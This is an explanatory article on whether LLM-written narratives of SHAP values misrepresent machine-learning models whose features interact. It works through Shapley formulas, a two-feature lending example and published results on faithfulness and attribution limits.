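# Do LLM narratives of SHAP values misrepresent models whose features interact?

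## Background: from a model's prediction to a written explanation

SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It assigns each of the model's inputs a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, and SHAP is now the usual choice for models that work on tables of data. Because most people can do little with a list of signed decimals, researchers since 2023 have been passing such lists to large language models, which turn them into a few sentences of prose.

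LLM narratives read well, but it is less clear whether they describe the model correctly. This is especially uncertain when inputs interact, because a list with one SHAP value per input has no entry for an effect that two inputs produce jointly.

### A model whose reasons nobody can read off

In the standard example, a lender's model takes in features of an applicant, such as income, debt and length of employment, and returns a probability of default. An old-fashioned scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each feature, so anyone can look up how many points an applicant lost for a short employment history.

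Newer models do not work like that. A typical example is the credit-scoring system that Pratama and Tseng (2026) built from 32,581 loan applications and eleven features in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. It combines four collections of decision trees, with 1,650 trees in total, and a neural network. A second, small network merges the five outputs into one probability. A decision tree splits applicants on one feature and then splits each group again on another, so the effect of short employment can depend on the branch an applicant is already in. Pratama and Tseng chose this mix of models so that it could pick up combinations such as a marginal credit grade together with short employment. Anyone with access can print every tree, but a loan officer could not work out from 1,650 printed trees why a particular applicant got a particular score.

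In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act set requirements for telling applicants why a lender turned them down, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026). The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses. Its Article 86 provides a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the AI system's role in a decision, as quoted in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026).

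### Coalitions, baselines and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on Lloyd Shapley's rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

The calculation requires the output the model would give if only some of the features were known. A coalition is a set of features that the method treats as known, while it sets the others to a baseline or averages over them. The value function v(S) is the model's output for coalition S minus the baseline output. It is zero for the empty coalition, and for the full set it is the prediction minus the baseline output.

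A model with eleven inputs will not run on five, so SHAP needs a rule for handling the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the known features. A common shortcut assumes that the features are independent. To compute the value of debt alone, a program then keeps the applicant's debt, fills in employment lengths from other people in the data, and averages the outputs. The alternative is to fill in the missing values from a single reference input. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions both kinds of baseline, an average output and the output for a chosen input. The choice has consequences, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the mathematics behind SHAP leaves the value function open.

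With a value function in hand, the SHAP value of feature i is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is how much the output changes when i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, since this happens in |S|! (n−|S|−1)! of the n! orders in which the features can be added one at a time. The SHAP value is therefore the feature's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders.

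One consequence is the efficiency property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) = \text{prediction} - \text{baseline}$$

In any single order, each feature's step starts from the output left by the previous one, so the steps add up to the total change in the output. Because this is true of every order, it is also true of the average across orders.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, once the value function is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy together with two other conditions. An absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. This is a reason to prefer SHAP to other methods that produce one number per feature, but not a reason to think that one number per feature is enough.

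### The lending example by hand

An example model predicts an applicant's risk of default from two features, debt and length of employment. Its baseline is a reference applicant with low debt and long employment, whose predicted risk is 10%. The predicted risk rises to 50% only when an applicant has both high debt and short employment, as does the applicant whose prediction is being explained.

| Features treated as known | Predicted risk | v, in percentage points |
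|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 0 |
| high debt | 10% | 0 |
| short employment | 10% | 0 |
| high debt and short employment | 50% | 40 |

There are two possible orders. If debt comes first, it adds nothing, and employment then adds 40 points. If employment comes first, it adds nothing and debt adds the 40. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 40 in the other, so each gets a SHAP value of 20. The formula agrees, since with two features both weights are one half:

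φ(debt) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 0) = 20

The two values sum to 40, which is the prediction of 50% minus the baseline of 10%, as efficiency requires.

The joint effect of two features may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The difference is their interaction:

interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second)

In the example this is 40 − 0 − 0 = 40 points, so the whole rise in risk is interaction. A negative result would mean that the two features together do less than their separate effects would suggest. For two features, the Shapley formula rearranges into something easier to read:

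φ(first) = v(first) + ½ × interaction

Each feature's SHAP value is its effect alone plus half of the pair's interaction, which in this example gives 0 + 20 = 20 points per feature. The two values don't show how much of each total comes from the interaction. A model without an interaction, in which each feature added 20 points by itself, would produce the same values.

The problem does not arise in a linear model, because its features do not interact. Lundberg and Lee show that, when the features are also independent, each SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. A loan officer could read a table of these values much like the old scorecard, though few people need SHAP for a linear model.

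### From the table to the story

For one prediction, a SHAP table lists each feature, the applicant's value for it, and its SHAP value. A language model, called the narrator, turns the table into prose, called the narrative. Research groups build this pipeline in much the same way, and one of the credit cases from Van den Bulck and colleagues is an example.

Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, on German loan records. It gave one applicant a 70% probability of being a bad risk. They then computed the SHAP values. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that the TreeSHAP algorithm computes these exactly and quickly for tree models. Pratama and Tseng, whose model combined trees and networks, had to use a slower general-purpose method. Van den Bulck and colleagues then ranked the seventeen features by the size of their SHAP values,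 ignoring the sign, and kept the top three.

The prompt for the narrator has five parts:

1. a description of the dataset and of what the model predicts;
2. an explanation of what SHAP values mean;
3. the applicant's profile, with each feature's average or distribution among accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal;
4. the three top features with their SHAP values;
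5. instructions on what to write and how.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of five narrators in the study, wrote a letter to the applicant. The letter lists the length of the loan as the most influential factor, followed by the checking account balance. It compares the 48 months requested with an average of about 18 among approved applicants, and says the applicant's credit history counted in their favour.

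Other versions differ slightly. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, keep four features and aim for ten sentences, and He and Martens (2026) follow them in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. In both, every row of the table gives a short description of the feature and its average over the dataset, so the narrator can call a value high or low.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also instruct the narrator to suggest why a feature could have contributed as it did. One narrative, about a football team's chance of winning a Man of the Match award, reports that two goals raised the probability and calls this logical because scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance. The SHAP table supports the claim that the goals raised the probability, but the reason comes from the language model's general knowledge of football. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues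 class this reason as an assumption and assess it separately from the narrative's agreement with the table.

Because the prompt includes only three or four features, their SHAP values no longer sum to the prediction minus the baseline. The prompt also omits the values of the separate coalitions, from which the program computed the averages. For the applicant in the lending example, the narrator would have to write its story from "high debt, +20" and "short employment, +20".

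### Where the practice came from and how far it has spread

People wrote up SHAP results by hand before language models were used for it. Martens, Hinns and colleagues introduced the current form with SHAPstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 the full SHAP table and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the predictive model could have made its prediction. They tried this on data about football, school results and German loans, and most of the lay readers they surveyed found the stories convincing.

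*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a more restrained system. Its narrator, GPT-4o, receives a sorted list of features, each with its value and SHAP contribution. In one example, a house's 2,090 square feet of living space has a contribution of 16,382.07, and the sample narrative reports that the space raises the predicted price by about $16,400, without suggesting why. Users write a few sample narratives, and the narrator copies their style. A second component grades each narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, and can withhold those that score badly. Zytek and colleagues added the system to Pyreal, an open-source library.

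There is some disagreement about how much of a story an explanation should tell. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) distinguishes descriptions, which list the contributions one after another, from narratives, which connect them, and writes up one credit case both ways. In the narrative version, the size of the loan counts against the applicant, the applicant's age of 22 pulls the assessment back, and renting is introduced as "building on that shift". Cedro and Martens favour narratives because people find connected accounts easier to follow, which is probably true. But SHAP values have no order, and nothing in the table shows that renting builds on age. The narrator adds the connecting words, and a reader could easily take them as information about how the model combines its features.

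By November 2025, Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues (2025) had published *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models*, which they describe as the first systematic review of this work. More applications have appeared since. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, generate separate accounts of diabetes and stroke predictions for patients, clinicians and data scientists. *NEURON* (2026) is another clinical system. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) covers energy systems, and *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2026) covers optical networks.

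It is much harder to say how many lenders, hospitals or schools send such text to real people. Van den Bulck and colleagues write that language models are "increasingly used" for this purpose, but they give no figure. Like most of the credit and education studies here, they draw their evidence from public datasets, including German loan applications from the 1970s.

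## What "faithful" means when an explanation passes through two steps

SHAP narratives are produced in two steps. A program reduces the model's behaviour to a table of SHAP values, and an LLM turns the table into prose. Studies of these narratives usually report a faithfulness score, which is usually high, but the score generally covers only the second step. A loan officer therefore usually can't conclude from a high score that the narratives describe the lender's model correctly.

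### Faithful and convincing are different things

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Much later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can easily be one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

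Language models are good at writing plausible text, so the distinction matters a great deal for narratives. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of putting into words how much each word of a film review or news item had influenced a classifier. Sentences built from fixed templates matched the importance scores by design. GPT-3.5 wrote freer explanations and sometimes got the scores wrong. In one case it presented two of the least important words in a business story as important. The study's ten participants still rated GPT-3.5's explanations by far the highest.

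Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. So when lay readers told Martens and colleagues that SHAPstories were convincing, they were rating plausibility. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

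Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model loses information, so the two will disagree on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. One model that SHAP explains badly, such as the two-feature lending example, is therefore no reason to give up on SHAP. That decision depends on how often real models behave like that one, and how badly the table misleads when they do.

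### What the scores cover

With a table between the model and the prose, there are three relations to check:

1. table to model: whether the SHAP table is true of how the model behaves;
2. narrative to table: whether the prose agrees with the table;
3. narrative to model: whether what the applicant reads is true of how the model behaves.

The applicant cares only whether the narrative is faithful to the model. Researchers mostly measure whether it is faithful to the SHAP table, which is much easier because they can extract the directions, ranks and values from the prose and compare them with the table. Feldhus and colleagues call this "explainer-faithfulness" and treat the link between the scores and the model as outside the writing task. This is sensible for people who study the writing, provided that somebody checks that link.

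Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compare narratives with the table, and say explicitly that the result carries over to the predictive model only on the assumption "that the SHAP table is itself fully faithful". He and Martens make the same assumption, and Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the SHAP output as a "ground truth". The assumption is also built into the field's categories. As He and Martens summarise it, the survey by Silvestri and colleagues sorts the evaluation of narratives into faithfulness to the explainer (the method that produced the table), linguistic quality and usefulness to people, but has no category for faithfulness to the predictive model.

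Sometimes "faithful" means even less. *DISSOLVR* (2026) presents a system that predicts whether chemicals dissolve and uses a language model to explain the predictions. To test the explanations, its developers replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised one and kept the prompt template the same. The narratives changed a great deal, and the paper concludes that they are "strictly faithful" to the evidence supplied. The test shows that the language model was not just repeating general chemistry. But a language model that reversed every sign in the table would also pass, because its text would change whenever the numbers did.

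*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) is an exception because part of its audit goes beyond the table. The audit first checks that the baseline, the cited contributions and a remainder add up to the stated estimate. It then uses simulated data, for which the researchers know which variables matter, to measure how well the explanations rank those variables above noise and how often they cite true interactions. This checks the explanations against the simulated data, not against the model. On real data, where nobody knows the right answer, the audit instead measures agreement with the attributions.

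### Four combinations, one of them odd

Call a table sound if it is faithful to the model. Crossing sound and unsound tables with accurate and inaccurate narratives gives four cases.

| | Narrative agrees with the table | Narrative contradicts the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound table** | true of the model | added error |
| **Unsound table** | inherited error | usually wrong, occasionally right by luck |

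Scoring a narrative by its agreement with the SHAP table separates the two columns but not the two rows, so a narrative that accurately repeats an error in the table gets full marks. Pratama and Tseng warn about this, calling a list of attributions "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it" and adding that anything built on the list inherits its noise.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues produced the case in the bottom right corner in an experiment. They took correct SHAP tables, reversed the signs and the order of importance, and gave the altered tables to four narrators. Some of these tables were absurd, implying, for instance, that scoring goals had hurt a football team's chances of an award. At their ordinary error rate, the narrators would have restored about 4% of the signs by accident, but they restored between 15% and 31%, depending on the narrator. Each restored sign contradicted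 the table in the prompt and agreed with the original one.

The narrators had no access to the predictive model, so they could not have detected that the tables were wrong. They probably followed common sense instead of the numbers, and common sense happened to match the original table. The same tendency does harm when a table is correct but surprising. He and Martens report a case in which a lack of family support had a positive SHAP value for a student's predicted success, but the narrator described it as a negative factor. If the model had learned this odd pattern, the narrative would have hidden it from someone checking the model, who would want to see it.

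### Why two good scores can still produce a wrong letter

Suppose we check the table against the model and the narrative against the table. Both checks must test the same property for us to conclude that the narrative is true of the model, and usually they do not.

In the lending example, the predicted risk rises from 10% to 50% only when an applicant has both high debt and short employment, and each feature has a SHAP value of 20 points. The table passes the obvious arithmetic test, because the two values add up to the full 40-point rise. It also passes an erasure test, a common check that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. The tester removes an important feature and checks whether the model's decision changes. Here, resetting the applicant's debt to the baseline changes the prediction considerably.

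A narrator then writes, "Your high debt raised your predicted risk by 20 points, and your short employment raised it by another 20." Both directions and both numbers match the table, so this check also gives a perfect score. The applicant reasonably concludes that with low debt the predicted risk would have been 30%, but the model would have predicted 10%. The three checks showed that the numbers add up, that removing a feature matters, and that the narrator copied the table correctly, but none tested whether lowering the debt would reduce the predicted risk by 20 points.

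*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, meaning changes to the input, and a stated tolerance. The attribution scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered such altered inputs. Suppose the only intervention is to reset both of the applicant's features together. The table predicts a fall of 40 points and the model's output falls by 40, so the table is faithful. If the intervention is instead to reset one feature, the table predicts a fall of 20 points, only half the actual fall of 40. A claim that the table is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the intervention.

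Shortening the table causes a similar mismatch, because testing the sum over the full list of features proves nothing about the three or four the applicant reads about.

### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Defenders of the lending table can point out that it contains no mistake. The SHAP value of debt is by definition an average, and 20 is the right average. On this view, a SHAP value is an exact answer to a defined question, so people can misread it but it cannot be unfaithful.

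The best support for this view comes from *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024), which argues that explanations like SHAP are statistics of functions, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. A mean does not show whether the data are skewed, and nobody calls it unfaithful for that. People also often misread correct statistics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but many people take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. That is their mistake, and they need training to correct it. By the same reasoning, the applicant who expected a risk of 30% misread a correct number.

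In Bordt and colleagues' view, a statistic is reliable in practice only if it has a clear link to a question that people have, and they think that feature attributions such as SHAP values lack one. The various attribution methods are all presented as ways to identify the important features, yet they give very different answers. Researchers have to establish separately whether a given statistic is faithful.

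The opposing view is that an explanation should be judged by what its users can justifiably infer from it. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that SHAP values address the question of why the model gave this prediction instead of its average one. They object that people have no standard procedure for turning the values into a statement about the model's behaviour, so they make up their own procedures.

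One of their examples has a single feature x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, the highest the model can give, so the SHAP value of x is +2. Someone who wants a higher output will notice that this value is positive and that x is already above average, and will try to raise x further, but any change to x lowers the output. Another example model multiplies independent features that each have an average of zero. Every feature's SHAP value is an equal share of the output, however large or small the feature's own value is. If two features have the values 12 and 1, the output is 12 and each gets a SHAP value of 6.

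*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. A defender can reply that nobody claimed that SHAP measures relevance in that sense. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers by citing claims that earlier researchers did make, such as the statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The counterexamples refute that statement if "no influence" has its ordinary meaning, but it is a theorem that a feature which adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. The two sides disagree about whether the ordinary meaning counts.

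A narrative's faithfulness has to include how it interprets the SHAP values. Bordt and colleagues say that working with SHAP requires training in data science, and even that may not be enough. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Loan applicants have no such training, so the narrator interprets the values for them. When it writes that high debt "raised your predicted risk by 20 points", it is making a claim about the model that is either true or false.

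In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to language models that explain their own answers. They hold that a faithful explanation should make it easier to predict how the model responds to related inputs.

An applicant is entitled to infer that the prediction would have been 20 points lower with low debt, because that is what the sentence means. Concluding that paying off the debt would make them a more reliable borrower goes beyond the sentence, which is about a prediction.

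Using separate terms for separate faults makes it easier to respect both views. A correctly computed SHAP table is exact, but it is incomplete about interactions. A narrative is faithful to the table if its statements agree with the table. A table or a narrative is faithful to the model if its statements, as a reader would understand them, correctly describe how the model behaves. A narrative that presents the 20 points as the average contribution of debt over all orders is incomplete but true. A narrative that presents the 20 points as what high debt added to the applicant's risk is still faithful to the table, but not to the model.

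## What additive Shapley values leave out

In the lending example, high debt and short employment each get a SHAP value of 20 points, although neither raises the predicted risk without the other. Very different models would produce the same two values. The narrator is given only the SHAP table, which is not enough to determine which of these models the lender uses.

### Three lending models with one table

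The three models below all predict a 10% risk for the reference applicant, who has low debt and long employment, and a 50% risk for the applicant with high debt and short employment. Their predictions differ for applicants with only one of these two problems.

| | Model A: each adds 20 points | Model B: both needed | Model C: either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither problem | 10% | 10% | 10% |
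| Risk with high debt only | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Risk with short employment only | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Risk with both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP value of debt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| SHAP value of employment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interaction | 0 | +40 | −40 |
| Fall in risk if debt were low | 20 | 40 | 0 |

In model A, a feature adds 20 points whether it comes first or second. In model B, it adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second, and in model C the reverse is true. Its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 20 points in all three models.

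The last row matters most to an applicant considering paying off a debt. In model C, low debt would not change the risk, because short employment alone keeps it at 50%.

With two features, a feature's SHAP value is its effect alone plus half of the interaction. Removing the feature from the full set changes the output by the SHAP value plus the other half. The SHAP value is therefore halfway between these two effects, and the table doesn't include the interaction needed to recover either. A, B and C are only three of the models that share this table, since one exists for every interaction between −40 and +40.

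Even specialists overlook this problem when they describe SHAP values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains one common version as the change in the prediction from setting the feature to its baseline value. That is correct for model A, but the actual change is 40 points in model B and zero in model C. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input is only one of the marginal contributions that a SHAP value averages.

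More features make the gap larger. A model with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values, not counting the empty coalition, and SHAP reduces them to n numbers. For Pratama and Tseng's eleven-feature credit model, it reduces 2,047 values to eleven. If the model is nearly additive, this reduction loses little, because the other values follow from those eleven. But the table doesn't show whether the model is nearly additive.

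### Reversed signs and misleading zeros

An interaction can also change the sign of a SHAP value. Take two features with v(first) = 10, v(second) = 30 and v(both) = 10. By itself, the first feature raises the output by 10. If the second feature is already there, adding the first lowers the output from 30 to 10. The SHAP values are:

φ(first) = ½ × 10 + ½ × (10 − 30) = −5

φ(second) = ½ × 30 + ½ × (10 − 10) = 15

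The Shapley values sum to 10, as they should. An LLM that follows the table will write that the first feature lowered the output by 5, although adding that feature raises the output by 10 in one order and lowers it by 20 in the other.

This happens in trained models too. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. The average prediction was 24%. For one case, knowing only that the light reading was 320 raised the expected prediction to 40%. Knowing only that the hour was 10 gave 25%, and adding the light reading lowered it to 1%. Light therefore contributes +16 points when it is added first and −24 when it is added second, and its SHAP value is the average, −4. Someone scanning a table of SHAP values would probably dismiss light as unimportant.

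Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give a similar example from a random forest trained on the passengers of the Titanic. The model predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. They added the features one at a time. When ticket class came before age, second class lowered the chance by about 7 points. When it came after age, it raised the chance by 48. They explain that most second-class passengers were adults, while most children travelled in third class, so a second-class ticket raised the chance of survival mainly for children. The SHAP value of class, averaged over all six orders, was +24. The sign is reasonable, but a narrative based on this value would leave out that the ticket helped because the passenger was two years old.

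A zero can be worse. *Shapley Residuals* includes an invented admissions rule that uses only gender g and department d, each coded as 1 or −1:

f(g, d) = g + d − 2gd

The rule admits an applicant if the result is above zero. A woman (g = 1) who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the rule rejects her. A man (g = −1) who applies to the same department scores 2, so the rule admits him. If the two features are independent and average zero, learning either one first raises the woman's expected score by 1, and learning the other then lowers it by 1. Both SHAP values are therefore zero, so an auditor who checked her SHAP table for discrimination would find a zero next to gender.

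*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. That inference is safe only if positive and negative contributions have not cancelled out.

### Where the interactions go

All these examples follow from one formula. Game theorists had long known a version of it, and Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) use it in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* to describe exactly what SHAP values contain.

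The formula splits the prediction into a separate contribution m(S) for every group of features S. For a single feature, m is its effect alone. For a pair, it is the interaction. For a larger group, it is whatever remains of v(S) after subtracting the contributions of all the smaller groups inside S. The SHAP value of feature i is then:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its own effect, half of each pairwise interaction it belongs to, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. The shares are equal because an interaction contributes only once all its features have been added, and each of those features is added last equally often across all possible orderings.

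*Shapley Residuals* and *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) both use the model f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃ to show what additive Shapley values leave out. The features are independent and average zero. In the case to explain, all three equal 1, so the output is 3. X₁ contributes 1 by itself. X₂ and X₃ contribute nothing alone and 2 together, which SHAP splits equally. The SHAP values are therefore 1, 1 and 1, the same as for the plain sum X₁ + X₂ + X₃. But in f, a small change in X₂ or X₃ from 1 moves the output twice as far as the same change in X₁.

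The extreme case is the product model from the 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, in which all d features get equal shares of the output. Because the features are independent, the expected output is the product of the known values and the averages of the unknown ones. Those averages are zero, so every coalition except the full one has a value of zero. A feature therefore contributes only when it is added last, which happens in 1/d of the orderings, so its Shapley value is f(x)/d. Lending model B has the same structure with two features.

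Kumar and colleagues compare this result with a deliberately crude rule that divides the total equally among every feature that has an effect. That rule would explain a linear model poorly because it would hide which features have large weights, but SHAP gives the same equal split for a product of centred features.

SHAP values include the effects of interactions, as defenders of SHAP often point out, because the method tries each feature in every possible coalition. In model B, the table includes all 40 points of interaction, 20 under debt and 20 under employment, and the values would not add up to the prediction without them. But the table doesn't show that these points come from an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions.

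A stronger reply is that a data scientist can compare different applicants' tables. For a second applicant with high debt but long employment, the SHAP value of debt is 20 in model A, 0 in model B and 40 in model C, so two tables are enough to separate the three models. Data scientists make this kind of comparison when they plot SHAP values for a whole dataset and see that people with the same debt have different values for it. But the narrators described so far get only one applicant's table, and the applicant gets only one letter.

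Another option is to attach a warning to each SHAP value, and *Shapley Residuals* proposes a measure for this. A feature that doesn't interact adds the same amount to every coalition. For each feature, the method uses least squares to find the value function that comes closest to changing by the feature's actual contribution when that feature is added and by zero when any other feature is added. At the full coalition, this fitted function equals the feature's SHAP value. The remaining mismatch is the Shapley residual, which is zero for every feature exactly when the original value function has no interactions.

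With two features, the residual is half the size of the interaction, so its size is 0 in model A and 20 in both B and C. From a size of 20, a loan officer could tell that low debt might not remove exactly the 20 points of risk attributed to it, but not whether it would remove 40 points or none. The exact calculation is also slow, and its developers put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

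The examples show that SHAP can mislead, but they don't show when it is safe to use. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) give an exact condition. They consider a set of possible models and call SHAP successful if it can answer any question about which of them is the real one. They prove that SHAP succeeds if and only if the models in the set have no feature interactions.

The sharing formula implies that, without interactions, a feature's SHAP value is its own effect, which depends only on that feature's value. Someone who knows the SHAP values for every possible value of each feature can draw one curve per feature, add up the curves and recover the model. With interactions, each SHAP value mixes a feature's own effect with shares of joint effects, and the curves no longer determine the model. Readers therefore can't answer some questions about an interacting model from its SHAP values,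 though this doesn't make every one of those values misleading.

Enouen and Liu consider SHAP generally trustworthy on a dataset if a generalized additive model, which sums one-feature curves without interactions, predicts as accurately as the black box. They also suggest checking whether the additive model can reproduce the black box's predictions. I would put more weight on this second check, because two equally accurate models can still give the same applicant different predictions.

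Bilodeau and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic result. It covers every attribution method that, like SHAP, has two properties. The values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get the value it would get from its own function alone. The result concerns how the model behaves near the case at hand, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output.

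The theorem has two conditions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight-line pieces outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Decision trees don't strictly meet it, because their output changes in steps, but a similar construction would probably work for them.

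Under these conditions, no rule for inferring from the SHAP value whether the output rises or falls with income is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A coin flip has a ½ probability of being right when the output rises and the same probability when it falls, so the two add up to 1. In the worst case, no rule based on the SHAP value has a higher total.

The proof needs only a model with one feature, where the SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output over the baseline data. Changing the model's output far from the applicant changes that average, and so the SHAP value, without changing how the model behaves near the applicant. So for any SHAP value, there is a model with that value whose output rises near the applicant and another whose output falls, and a reader can't tell from the value which model produced it.

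According to Enouen and Liu, SHAP should succeed on one-feature models because these have no interactions. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is compatible with this because it assumes less information. Enouen and Liu's proof uses the SHAP values for every change to a single feature, which form a whole curve, while Bilodeau and colleagues use only the values for one case, which is one point on each curve. A loan applicant who receives one letter also has information about only one case.

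Enouen and Liu also object to such tests. In their view, a SHAP value measures the height of a curve, not its slope, so nobody should expect it to show which way the output will move when a feature changes. That is a fair defence of SHAP, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know which way to change a feature.

A worst-case theorem could still be harmless if the bad models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for a range of baselines, the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They advise deciding on the question first and then running the model on altered inputs. One extra run with low debt would be enough to distinguish the three lending models, because they return 30%, 10% and 50%.

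### Interaction in the model, correlation in the data

People easily confuse interaction with correlation. Debt and employment interact if the model's response to one depends on the value of the other. They are correlated if applicants with high debt also tend to have short employment. Either can occur without the other, because interaction is a property of the model and correlation is a property of the applicants.

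How much correlation affects a SHAP table depends on how the value function fills in unknown features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional value function, which draws the unknown features only from people who match the known ones. The common shortcut, an interventional value function, draws them from anyone in the data. The two agree if the features are independent.

Model A adds 20 points for each problem. If half of all applicants have both problems and the other half have neither, the average prediction is 30%.

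- **Interventional:** With high debt known, half the draws have short employment and half have long, so the expected risk is 40%, a rise of 10 points. Short employment alone also gives 10, and both together give 20. The interaction is zero, as it should be for this model.
- **Conditional:** Everyone with high debt also has short employment, so knowing the debt already takes the expected risk to 50%, a rise of 20 points. Short employment alone also gives 20, and both together still give 20. The interaction is −20, although the model only adds.

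Both methods produce SHAP values of 10 and 10, so here too the same table can result from two different situations. Enouen and Liu use the conditional version and call this second kind of interaction redundancy, as opposed to synergy. In their example, a forest dataset, altitude and soil type share some information about which trees grow there. Redundancy counts as an interaction in their theorem, so correlations in the data alone can violate its condition.

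Interventional and conditional SHAP values often differ. Take the model x₁ + 3x₂, where both features equal 1 and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional values are 1 and 3, the same as the weights. *Shapley Residuals* shows that the conditional values are 1 + α and 3 − α, where α is the correlation between the features. As α approaches 1, both values approach 2, and they no longer show that one weight is three times the other.

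A conditional value function can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sivill and Flach describe the model X₁ + X₃ on data where X₂ always equals X₃. If every feature has mean zero and X₁ is independent of the other two, an input with all three features equal to 1 has interventional values of 1, 0 and 1, and conditional values of 1, ½ and ½. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a lender's model relies on a stand-in for race may want an unused but related feature to receive credit. But a letter that attributed a denial to a feature the model never uses would serve the applicant badly.

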